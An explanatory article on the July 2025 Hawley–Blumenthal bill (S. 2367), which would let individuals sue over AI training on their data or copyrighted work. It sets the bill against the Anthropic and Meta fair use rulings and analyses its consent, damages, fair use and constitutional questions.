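# The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act: the Hawley–Blumenthal Bill of July 2025

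## Why did two senators propose a right to sue over AI training data?

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) on 21 July 2025. The bill would create a federal tort, meaning a civil wrong defined by national law, for using a person's data or copyrighted work without express, prior consent. It would give the injured person a private right of action, which is the right to sue directly instead of waiting for a government agency to act.

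The bill's best-known target is the training of generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Developers train these systems by running them over huge collections of existing material and adjusting the model's internal numbers as they go. Much of that material belongs to somebody, and when the bill appeared, it was unsettled in American law whether developers needed the owner's permission to use it. Two federal judges had just given conflicting accounts of the law.

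### The law in July 2025

Copyright gives the author of an original work a set of exclusive rights, among them the right to copy the work and the right to distribute copies. It protects the way an author expresses something. Ideas, facts and writing style stay free for anyone to borrow. A developer that trains a model on a novel copies the whole book along the way, so on its face the training infringes. Developers answer with fair use, a defence that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976 and that allows some copying without a licence. Judges apply it case by case, weighing four factors:

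1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", which means that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a factual compilation.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The copier carries the burden of proving fair use, and the Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important. A defendant whose fair use defence fails does not usually have to shut down and will often just have to buy a licence, as Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Ordinary people own the copyright in a story or photograph from the moment they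 create it, but they generally have to register an American work before suing.

Personal data had much weaker protection. In July 2025, the United States had no general federal privacy law. Congress had passed separate laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, bank customers' data and what websites collect from children under 13. Government agencies mostly enforce these laws, and patients cannot sue under the federal health privacy law. Copyright does little to protect personal data, because facts about a person have no author. A parent who posts a family photograph owns the copyright in the picture, but not in the names, faces or birthday it reveals.

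### Two rulings in one week

The first major ruling on training a generative model came on 23 June 2025. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how Anthropic got its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and articles. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred this to a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 the company started buying print books instead, often second-hand, and spent many millions of dollars on them. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept both sets of files in a permanent central library, from which engineers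 picked material for training.

Alsup analysed each use separately. He held that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed within the company. Keeping a library of pirated books was not, because Anthropic could have bought the books it took. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies, but the case settled before it took place.

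The ruling on training is narrower than it sounds, because the authors never alleged that Claude had given any user a passage that infringed their books. Anthropic ran filtering software to prevent this, and Alsup said more than once that infringing output would make it a different case. But he dismissed the worry that Claude would help other people write competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

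Two days later Chhabria, who sits on the same court, ruled in Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors, among them Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued over the books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Meta won, but much of the opinion supports the authors' side. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because a child who learns to write does not become a product that lets anyone generate endless competing books. He was concerned about market dilution, in which large numbers of machine-made romances, biographies or gardening guides could take sales from human authors even if no single book copied any other. He thought Agatha Christie's sales would probably survive this, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed.

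The authors lost because they had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it, and their two other theories failed. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on book sales after the release of Llama 3. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but even prompts designed to make it do so produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because if the unpaid fee for the disputed use counted as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

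The judgment bound only the thirteen authors. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* highlighted Chhabria's prediction that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win". The outcome did not depend on this prediction, so other judges may choose whether to follow it.

The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, and so found the downloading transformative as well. He let one claim continue, that Meta had passed pirated books on to other people while downloading them.

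The US Copyright Office had already taken a position in part three of its report on AI and copyright, released on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. According to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the Office said it was responding to inquiries from Congress and expected no substantive changes in the final text. McDermott Will & Schulte's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material* (2025) recounts that President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the release. The report is advisory, and her removal left some doubt about how long it would remain the official view.

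The Office and Alsup disagreed about whether lost licensing income counts against fair use. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act gives authors no right to exploit it. The Office counted the lost opportunity as a harm that weighs against fair use. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, drew this contrast in its analysis of the Bartz ruling. Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the Office's view that the public benefit of AI does not excuse unlicensed use where licences exist or are likely to be feasible. The Office's approach better reflects commercial practice, since publishers had begun to sell such licences. But it does not by itself resolve Chhabria's circularity problem, because a market for licences develops only if buyers believe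 that they need a licence.

An author deciding whether to sue in July 2025 therefore had conflicting guidance. Two judges on the same court disagreed about dilution and piracy, and an agency disagreed with both judges about licence fees.

### The hearing of 16 July

Hawley chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, and five days before introducing the bill he held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026), lists three senators as present: Hawley and the Democrats Richard Durbin and Peter Welch. Blumenthal sat on the subcommittee but is not on the list. There were five witnesses:

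- Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for the authors suing Meta
- Michael Smith, who studies piracy at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bhamati Viswanathan, a law professor at New England Law School
- David Baldacci, the thriller writer
- Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University

Only Lee defended the fair use rulings, and urged Congress to let the courts finish. No AI company had a witness at the table.

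Pritt, who was arguing the same case in court, gave the largest numbers. He told the senators that Meta had pirated "well over 200 terabytes" of books and articles, which he compared to 20 times the printed collection of the Library of Congress, and had sent more than 40 terabytes to other people. In his written statement, *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (2025), he alleged that Meta downloaded over 134 terabytes of this material between April and July 2024 through Anna's Archive, a site that gathers several shadow libraries in one place.

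Meta fetched the files by torrenting, in which a computer collects pieces of a file from many other users and, on the usual settings, sends pieces back out. Chhabria's order partly confirms Pritt's account, since Meta did not dispute that it had torrented two shadow libraries. The parties disputed whether Meta had uploaded anything, and how much, and Meta said that any uploading did not necessarily include the plaintiffs' books. Hawley spoke of "billions of books", but Pritt, his witness, had described many millions of works running to billions of pages.

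Hawley then put Meta employees' internal messages on posters. "I don't think we should use pirated material," one had written. Another said that the trouble was "the piracy (and us knowing and being accomplices)". A third wanted to "cut some corners here and there" so that "the bad guys" would not win. Hawley took this to mean China, until Pritt said he thought it meant OpenAI and other competitors. In a later exchange, an engineer wrote that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right", and another explained that keeping the work off Facebook's servers avoided the "risk of tracing back the seeder", meaning the computer that sends files out.

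The messages are good evidence that some staff thought the practice was wrong and that some wanted to hide it, but weaker evidence that Meta broke the law. Lee pointed out that Chhabria had seen the messages and the advice of Meta's lawyers, and had declined to apply the exception that removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client uses the advice to commit a crime or fraud.

Baldacci testified about a different company, OpenAI. His son had asked its chatbot, ChatGPT, for a plot that read like a David Baldacci novel, and within about five seconds it produced three pages containing plot lines, twists and character names from "pretty much every book I'd ever written". He said it felt as though someone had backed a truck up to his imagination, and he concluded that OpenAI must have trained on his novels. The output alone does not quite prove that, since reviews and plot summaries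 contain much of the same detail. Copyright also does not protect an author's style. His stronger evidence was a database he said he had seen in a class action, and he believed the defendants had conceded taking at least 44 of his novels. Lee replied that if a chatbot can reproduce an author's books so easily, the author should say so in the complaint, because the plaintiffs in the June cases had failed to show infringing output.

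Smith cited a review of more than 40 peer-reviewed papers on digital piracy that he and his colleagues had done for the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2020. They concluded that piracy cuts creators' income and investment in new work, and that enforcement can reverse the damage. He expected the same from AI training, but this was an extrapolation, since the papers covered people downloading songs and films, not companies building models. He made a more telling point when he described negotiating with an AI company as negotiating "with a gun held to your head", because the company can take the work anyway if the author refuses its offer.

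Viswanathan compared training on pirated books to drag racing in a stolen car, one crime on top of another. But she proposed enforcing ordinary licensing practice as the remedy, and told the senators that "we don't even need new legislation in some ways". Hawley, by contrast, said that Congress had to change the law if what Meta had done was not infringement.

Personal data, the subject of the bill's other half, hardly came up at the hearing. Almost the only mention came near the end, when Hawley asked why "a working guy who puts something on Facebook" should have his things taken.

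### What the sponsors said they wanted

In the 21 July announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), the two senators gave rather different reasons for the bill. Hawley said AI companies were robbing Americans and leaving artists and writers with "zero recourse". Blumenthal, who did not mention artists, wanted companies to be liable when they collect, sell or share personal information without express consent. He also wanted people to have their own legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone".

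About a week later, Hawley made the point about recourse more strongly in an interview with St. Louis Public Radio, which KCUR also ran as *Sen. Josh Hawley's bill would let people sue AI firms*. "Right now, you can't sue any of these people," he said. "They're all immune." This is wrong for copyright, as Hawley had reason to know. At his own hearing, Lee had counted 44 pending lawsuits, and Pritt was there because he was litigating one of them. The day after the hearing, Alsup filed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), which let authors sue Anthropic as a group over its pirated books.

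It would be fairer to say that authors can sue but may well lose to a fair use defence, as the thirteen in the Meta case had just done. Hawley was more accurate about personal data. Someone whose photographs or posts went into a training set had no general federal privacy law to sue under, and may have clicked through terms of service that gave the platform broad permission.

Hawley expected the right to sue to lead companies to pay for training data. He told St. Louis Public Radio that the bill would force companies to ask permission first. "And if enough people say no, they'll start offering to compensate," he said. Chhabria had similarly predicted that companies would find a way to pay for copyrighted works if those works were as necessary as the companies said. His order also shows why that could be slow. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences,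 but the company found that individual authors, not their publishers, usually held the training rights, and that no organisation existed to license those rights collectively.

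## What would the bill forbid, and what could a person win in court?

The official text of S. 2367, the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), would make anyone who exploits an individual's covered data without that individual's express, prior consent liable to the individual. The conduct must occur in or affect interstate or foreign commerce, as almost any commercial AI developer's would. The rest of the short bill defines the terms in this provision and sets rules for the lawsuit.

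The bill would give people a right to sue, but it contains no separate prohibition on training and creates no crime, no fine and no role for a regulator. A developer that trained on a novel without asking would be in roughly the position of a newspaper that had libelled someone, facing consequences only if the injured person sued. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could amount to a ban for one company, but only if somebody sued it and persuaded a judge to grant the order. Much of the press coverage nevertheless described the bill as a ban. TheWrap's *New Congressional Bill Bans AI Companies From Training on Copyrighted Works* reported that AI companies would be "barred by federal law" from using such material, and Axios (2025) listed a bar on training and the right to sue as two separate provisions. The sponsors encouraged this reading, since the announcement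 from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley also promised to "bar" companies from training on copyrighted works.

### What counts as covered data

A plaintiff would first have to show that the defendant used covered data. The definition takes in three kinds of material:

1. Information that identifies or describes a specific person, or that someone could reasonably link to one, even indirectly.
2. Information that somebody derived from such personal information, or used to work it out.
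3. Material that an individual generated and that copyright protects, "regardless of whether the copyright has been registered".

The bill's examples of personal data include IP addresses, location data, biometric information, browsing history and purchasing patterns. The definition also includes predictions that go into a profile of a person or group. If a shop guessed from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, both the guess and the purchases would be covered data. The definition has no exception for facts already public.

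Commentators disagreed about what the bill was mainly for. IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies' Use of Copyrighted Works* (2025) described it as "chiefly" a measure about copyrighted works, while National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) called data privacy its primary aim. The text fits the second description better, because two of the three kinds of covered data are personal information and the bill's official statement of purpose refers to "individuals' data" without mentioning copyright.

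The copyright category covers blog posts, holiday photos and fan fiction as well as published novels. A single photograph could also support two claims against a company that scraped it, one from the photographer, whose work is copyrighted, and one from a person identifiable in the picture.

### Which acts create liability, and for whom

The bill would forbid appropriating, using, collecting, processing, selling or otherwise exploiting covered data without consent. Despite the bill's title, none of these acts has to involve AI. A data broker that sold a phone's location history without consent would be liable even if the data was never used in an AI model.

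The bill specifies that the list includes two things that generative AI companies do. One is training a generative system that the provider sells, rents, licenses or otherwise uses, which covers even a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The other is producing output that contains a person's covered data, or that "imitates, replicates, or is substantially derived from" it. Training a non-generative system, such as face recognition software, could still count as "using" or "processing" the data.

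A person could therefore sue over training alone, without showing that the model ever reproduced her work. The authors' case against Anthropic had been narrower because it involved no infringing output. She could also sue over output alone, for example if a chatbot gave out her home address. The word "imitates" has no obvious counterpart in copyright law, which does not protect style, and how much it covers is open to dispute.

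The liability sentence does not require the defendant to have known that the data belonged to someone or to have meant any harm. The bill also lets the individual sue anyone who "aided and abetted" the exploitation. It does not define the phrase, which in law usually means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong. A hosting company that knowingly stored pirated books for a developer might be liable.

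The bill would let only an "individual" sue, but it would impose liability on "any person". A company could therefore probably be sued but could not bring a claim, although TheWrap reported that the bill would let "both individuals and companies" sue. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, Justice Sotomayor (2012) explained for the Supreme Court that "individual" ordinarily means a human being, whereas "person" in an Act of Congress usually includes companies. The Court therefore rejected a suit against the Palestinian Authority by the relatives of a man who died in Palestinian custody, because they had sued under a law that allows torture victims to sue "an individual". Congress can give "individual" a wider meaning, but nothing in S. 2367 suggests that it has one there.

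Under the bill, a newspaper company could not sue over its archive, although a freelance writer whose articles were in it might. AdExchanger's *Sorry, LLMs* got this right but was wrong to add that lawmakers wanted to define fair use more clearly, since that phrase does not appear in the bill. The bill requires that an individual generated the work, but not that she still owns the copyright. Under the Copyright Act, by contrast, only the owner of an exclusive right in a work can sue for infringement. An author who had signed her rights over to a publisher might therefore have a claim under the bill even though the publisher had none.

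### What counts as consent

A company's most obvious defense would be that the person consented. The bill defines express, prior consent as a clear, affirmative act, made before the use, that shows "freely given, informed, and unambiguous" agreement to that specific use. Silence or permission given after training ended would not count. An author who let a company index her book for a search engine would not have consented to the book's use in training a chatbot.

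Even clear consent would be invalid if the company obtained it through coercion or deception. It would also be invalid if the company made it a condition of using a product or service and the use of the data went beyond what was reasonably necessary to provide that product or service. A photo-sharing app, for example, could require permission to store its users' pictures and show them to their friends, because it has to do both to provide the service. It could also ask for permission to train an image generator on the pictures, but it could not lock out users who refused.

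To pass the pictures to another company, the app must also name each third party when it asks for consent, and present the names in a way that ensures the user sees and acknowledges them. This disclosure must be separate from the privacy policy and terms of service, and a link to those documents is not enough. "We may share your data with our partners" would fail because it names no third party, and consent based only on such wording would be unenforceable.

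Hawley described the consent rules as stricter than they are. According to KCUR, he said the bill explicitly bars clickwraps, the long blocks of terms that users must get through before entering a site. The word "clickwrap" does not appear in the bill, and the rule against links applies only to third parties. National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) noted that the bill does not address whether a company could get consent for itself through a "browsewrap", terms that a site merely links to.

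The general definition probably settles that question anyway, because a person who browses a site without clicking on anything has not performed a clear, affirmative act. A clickwrap agreement is a closer case because clicking "I agree" is an act, but the company would have to show that someone who clicked past 40 pages of terms was informed and agreed to training in particular. It would also lose if it required the click for entry and did not need the training to run the service.

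The bill makes lack of consent part of the wrong, so the plaintiff would allege that she never agreed. It also makes consent an affirmative defence, meaning a ground for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove. The natural reading is that the plaintiff only has to raise the point and the company must then produce evidence that she consented. That would be hard for a developer that had scraped the open web, since it would probably have had no contact with most of the people whose data it took.

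### What the winner gets

An individual who wins may recover compensatory damages equal to the greatest of:

- her actual damages, meaning the loss she can prove
- three times any profits from the exploitation of her covered data
- $1,000

A person who sues successfully could also win punitive damages, an injunction, and legal fees and costs. Punitive damages are extra money meant to punish the defendant, and the bill doesn't cap them or specify how badly a defendant must behave to owe them.

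National Law Review's July article called these sums "civil penalties", and *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Lets Americans Sue AI Firms Over Data* (Shein, 2025) referred to "financial penalties for violations". Civil penalties usually go to the government, but under this bill all the money would go to the person who sued.

The $1,000 minimum appears to apply to each person, however many of their works or photographs are in a training set. The profits measure, which is three times what the company made from a person's data, exceeds $1,000 only when the company made more than about $333 from that data, which is unlikely for most people. If a developer made $1 billion in profit from training on seven million books, and every book contributed equally, each book would account for about $143. Three times that is $429, so an author of one book with no provable loss would receive the $1,000.

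### Hypothetical case: a novelist with an unregistered book

A novelist self-publishes a book and never registers the copyright. A year later, an AI company trains a chatbot on it without asking her. She cannot prove that she lost any sales, but she can show that the company made a $500 profit from her book.

Her actual damages are zero, and three times the profit is $1,500. Because that is more than the $1,000 minimum, she would receive $1,500 in compensatory damages. If the profit had been $200, tripling it would give only $600, and she would receive the $1,000 minimum.

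She would do worse under the Copyright Act, even if the company had no fair use defence. Section 411 of the Act, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, would require her to register the book before suing, and applying is not enough. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019), a news organisation applied to register its articles but sued before the Copyright Office had acted. The justices unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit. They acknowledged that processing times had grown from a week or two in 1956 to many months, but left it to Congress to fix the delay.

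Once the Office registers the book, the novelist can recover for earlier copying too, so this rule only makes her wait. Section 412 of the Act limits her more, because it denies statutory damages and legal fees to an owner who registered after the infringement began, unless the work was registered within three months of publication. Statutory damages are sums that a court can award without proof of loss or profit. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* (2024) sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing, the court can award as little as $200.

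| | S. 2367 | Copyright Act, late registration | Copyright Act, timely registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before suing | Not required | Required | Required |
| Damages for this book | $1,500 | $500 | $500, or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 (up to $150,000 if wilful) |
| Punitive damages | Available | Not among the Act's remedies | Not among the Act's remedies |
| Her legal fees if she wins | Recoverable | Not recoverable | At the judge's discretion |

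Legal fees could matter more to her than the damages, because few lawyers would take a $500 case if the client had to pay them. The bill provides fees only for an individual who wins. Under the Copyright Act, a judge can award fees to whichever side wins, so an author who sues and loses may have to pay the company's lawyers.

An author who registers her copyright on time could still do better under copyright law. A court could award her $30,000 for a single book without finding that the company acted wilfully, while under the bill she would need punitive damages to get much more than $1,500. The bill does not repeal the copyright remedies, so she could presumably claim under both laws.

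Copyright law also treats profits more generously. The owner need only prove the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must then prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from other sources. The bill has no such rule, so the novelist might have to prove the $500 herself, which would be difficult for one book among millions. Copyright owners can also recover their own losses on top of the infringer's profits, as long as no money is counted twice. If the novelist could prove a $5,000 loss as well as the $500 profit, she would get $5,500 under copyright law and $5,000 under the bill, before any punitive damages.

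Congress deliberately limited the remedies for people who register late. The 1976 House report, printed with the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, explains that registration would no longer be compulsory for published works, so Congress should encourage it "in some practical way" because the records are useful to the public. S. 2367 would weaken that incentive by offering damages and fees without registration. It would also help the many people who write or take photographs and never think to register their work.

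### Hypothetical case: 100,000 people with scraped photographs

Suppose a company scrapes photographs of 100,000 people from social media without their consent and trains an image generator on the photographs. None of the people can prove a financial loss. If they sued as a class and won, each would be entitled to at least $1,000, so the company would owe at least $100 million before punitive damages and legal fees. The profits measure would raise that total only if the company had made more than about $33 million from the photographs, assuming an equal share for each person.

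In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Without a class action, most of the 100,000 would probably never sue over $1,000. Companies often prevent class actions through their terms of service. These may include a predispute arbitration agreement, which sends any future dispute to a private arbitrator, and a waiver of the right to join a group case. The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements.

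S. 2367 would override that Act and make both kinds of term unenforceable for claims under the bill. A judge would decide whether the rule covers a particular agreement, even if the contract gives that decision to the arbitrator. Arbitration clauses in contracts between employers and unions would be exempt, but they could not take away a worker's right to enforce a statute in court.

These rules would matter most when a social media company trained on its own users' pictures, because an outside scraper usually has no contract with the people pictured. A judge would still have to find that the claims had enough in common to proceed as a class action, and the company might argue that some users had consented and others had not. If the judge refused to certify the class, each person would have only an individual claim.

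The bill preserves every state law in force on the day of enactment and describes its own protection as a minimum. It has no preemption clause, which would displace state law. States could set stricter rules, such as damages of $5,000 per person, and a company that complied with the federal rules could still be liable under the state ones. The bill does not expressly preserve weaker state laws passed after enactment.

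## Would it end the fair use defence, and what do supporters and critics say?

Consent is the only defence that S. 2367 names, and the bill does not mention fair use. A developer that scraped the web or downloaded a shadow library does not have that consent. The law firm Miller Canfield, writing in National Law Review on 4 August 2025, concluded that the bill would make fair use, the defence on which AI companies mainly rely, effectively "meaningless".

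### What would remain of fair use

Miller Canfield is probably right about claims under the bill. Section 107 of the Copyright Act provides that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", but the new claim would not depend on infringement. A developer could prove that its use was transformative and harmed no market and still lose, because neither fact is relevant to consent.

Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books it had bought and scanned to train its models was fair. If the company trained a new model on the same scans after the bill became law, the authors could sue under the new claim, and Anthropic would need evidence that they had agreed to the training. Buying a second-hand copy would not show that agreement. Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated books would no longer decide who was liable, though it might still affect punitive damages.

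Chris Mammen, a partner at the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, told AdExchanger that the bill does not seek to displace earlier rulings or suggest that there is no such thing as fair use. He is right about copyright suits. Section 107 would stay in force and would still apply to cases brought by film studios, newspaper companies and other businesses that could not sue under the bill. But an individual author who could sue under either law would choose the bill, because fair use would not be a defence.

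A developer could still ask a judge to read fair use into the bill, arguing that a work is not "protected by copyright" against fair use. This argument is weak because the phrase describes the work, not how someone used it. The developer could add that the bill never calls consent the only defence, and that judges often assume Congress meant a new tort to carry the usual tort defences. However, fair use is not one of those defences, and it comes from a statute that the bill does not cite.

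The constitutional argument is better. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to longer copyright terms, partly because copyright law has its own safeguards for speech, including fair use. A second federal right over the same works, without that safeguard, would be easier to challenge. Judges prefer to interpret a statute in a way that avoids constitutional doubt, but S. 2367 has very little wording that would allow them to do so. A judge with such doubts seems more likely to hold that the bill cannot constitutionally apply to a particular defendant, such as a book critic, than to add the four-factor fair use test that Congress left out.

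Book critics would have reason to worry, because the bill covers any "use" of an individual's copyrighted material, with or without AI. At the July hearing, Viswanathan named education, criticism and commentary as well-established fair uses. In a written statement for the hearing, collected in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Too Big to Prosecute?* (2025), the Association of American Publishers explains that its members also rely on fair use to print images in history books and to quote from copyrighted works in critical biographies. On a literal reading of the bill, a biographer who quoted a living novelist's letters without asking would owe the novelist at least $1,000.

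One sentence in the bill could remove the doubt, either by preserving fair use or by excluding it for AI training. A later Senate draft at least addresses the subject. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a nearly 300-page discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released on 18 March 2026. The draft's table of contents, from her office, lists a "clarification" on AI training and fair use.

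### Journalism, research and search engines

The bill is just as broad on personal data. The U.S. Senate text has no exception for a newspaper that reports a senator's share trades, an epidemiologist working from patient records, or a website that republishes court judgments, though all three use information about specific people who have not consented. This is a much stronger objection than Miller Canfield's, which was only that the definition of covered data "could be clearer as to its boundaries".

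Search engines would have a particular problem because doing nothing does not count as consent under the bill. Most publishers let search engines copy their pages because they want the traffic, according to the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers whose statement is also in the Senate Judiciary Committee addendum. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid, but a blogger who never created one has permitted the copying only by doing nothing.

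Under the bill, a university that trained a language model on web pages could face the same claims as Meta if its work affected interstate commerce. Lee told the Senate Judiciary Committee that training on very large datasets began with university researchers, not technology companies. Unlike the bill, the European Union's general data protection law exempts purely personal and household activity, requires member states to make exceptions for journalism and academic expression, and accepts several legal grounds besides consent for using data.

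The best reply is based on the words "otherwise exploits" at the end of the bill's list of forbidden acts. Judges often use a general term like this to interpret the words before it, so they might hold that "uses" and "collects" cover only exploitative conduct. That would help the epidemiologist more than the newspaper, which makes money from what it prints. A committee could also add exceptions to the bill, as committees often do.

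### Free speech

The 2025 articles on the bill by Miller Canfield and Barnes & Thornburg do not discuss the First Amendment. The most relevant precedent is probably *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had barred pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed if the records would be used for marketing, and had barred drug companies from using them that way. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3. The majority treated creating and sharing information as speech, and objected that Vermont let others, such as academic researchers, use the same records.

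An AI developer would argue that training a model and generating output are also ways of creating and sharing information. The sponsors could reply that Vermont singled out one purpose and one group of speakers, while their bill applies to nearly everyone. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case with a broad privacy law that allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, citing the federal health privacy law as an example.

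Each exception the sponsors added for journalism or research would answer one objection but make the bill look a little more like Vermont's law. The comparison with health privacy law is also limited, because that law binds hospitals and insurers, which receive information in confidence, whereas S. 2367 would bind a stranger who found the information on a public website. The bill would probably survive a challenge from a data broker that sold people's location histories and fail against a newspaper that printed true facts of public interest. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on AI training.

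### Whether the plaintiff has suffered an injury

Federal courts hear only cases in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, and Congress cannot waive the rule by creating a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses recover damages, but not the other 6,332, because their files had never left the company.

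In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 people whose misleading credit reports had been sent to third parties had standing to seek damages, but 6,332 whose reports had not been sent did not. Someone whose blog post is in a training set but never reappears looks a lot like the 6,332. If a chatbot gave out her home address, she would look more like the 1,853. Authors are in a stronger position than either, because American courts have treated unauthorised copying as an injury since the first Copyright Act in 1790. This objection about standing also comes from comparing the bill's text with the case law, and neither firm's 2025 article raised it.

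The bill partly addresses this by letting people sue in state court. State courts do not have to follow the federal injury rule, and Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that they might become the only place to bring such claims. A company could move a case to federal court, but a judge who found no injury would normally have to send it back. Claims over training alone would therefore probably be scattered among state courts, some of which have their own injury rules.

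S. 2367 does not cap damages. If a training set contained something linkable to 200 million people, the $1,000 minimum would come to $200 billion. Congress has already limited this kind of liability in consumer credit, where the Truth in Lending Act caps statutory damages in a class action at $1 million or one per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

### Data taken before the bill became law

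Two days after the bill appeared, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg objected in National Law Review that the bill does not clarify whether it applies to systems already trained on covered data. Developers therefore could not tell whether they would have to retrain those systems on permitted material to avoid liability.

Developers would probably not be liable under S. 2367 for training they finished before enactment. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume a statute does not create new liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. S. 2367 has no effective date and no provision applying it to past conduct.

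Selling the finished model might not count as a new act. But the bill also covers output that contains or imitates a person's covered data, so every answer the model gave after enactment could count as one. A filter like Anthropic's would reduce this risk but might not catch output that merely "imitates" someone's work. Keeping the old dataset and using it to train a successor would also count as a new act.

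### Whether a publisher's licence would be enough

The bill's wording could expose a developer to lawsuits even if it pays a newspaper for its archive, as the bill's supporters want. The bill requires consent from the individual, and a freelance reporter who wrote for the paper in 2010 never agreed to AI training. Her contract may have given the paper every right in her articles, but that is hardly specific and informed consent to a use nobody had mentioned to her. On this reading, she could sue the developer despite its licence, and perhaps also the newspaper for selling her work. AdExchanger made the related point that the bill would affect publishers of individuals' copyrighted work.

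A publisher could answer that an author may authorise someone else, such as an agent, to consent for her. This might work for new contracts with a clear AI clause. But the bill also requires the company to name each third party when it seeks consent, which would complicate the collective licensing that rights holders favour. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright businesses, told the subcommittee that organisations such as Created by Humans and ProRata.ai let a developer license many people's works in one agreement. If such an organisation signed up authors before finding buyers, it would probably have to ask every author again for each new buyer.

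The bill also does not mention heirs or estates. Copyright generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death, but a dead author cannot consent, so an estate might have to rely on copyright law, where the developer could plead fair use.

### Creators and other rights holders

The Authors Guild welcomed the bill and urged Congress to pass it quickly. It argued that AI companies had trained on books from criminal pirate sites, and that their models now produce synthetic books that compete with real ones and divert royalties. It also cited its own survey, which found that full-time authors earned $10,000 a year from their books. The $1,000 minimum is a tenth of that income, so the bill would matter to most authors mainly if it led to regular licence fees. The Guild already had partnerships with AI licensing companies.

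Other rights holders had asked for quite different things in the hearing statements, none of which discusses S. 2367. The table compares some of their requests with the bill.

| Group | What it asked for | What S. 2367 would do |
|---|---|---|
| Association of American Publishers | Disclosure of the works used in training; a ban on government purchases of models trained on pirate sites; action by law enforcement and trade officials | None of these |
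| Coalition of conservative groups led by the Article III Project | No copyright exemption for AI; licences before training | Create no exemption; require consent from individuals |
| Motion Picture Association | Case-by-case fair use, with no special rules for AI training; court orders blocking pirate sites | Impose a single rule on training; no site blocking |
| Society of Composers & Lyricists | Consent, credit and payment | Require consent, but not credit or payment |
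| Center for AI and Digital Policy | A federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness; an end to the trade regulator's long investigation of OpenAI | Possibly cover such copies as output that "imitates"; nothing on the investigation |

The position of the film studios, which also use other people's copyrighted work, is the hardest to reconcile with the bill. Their association wrote that it was neither helpful nor correct to generalise that training is always lawful or never lawful.

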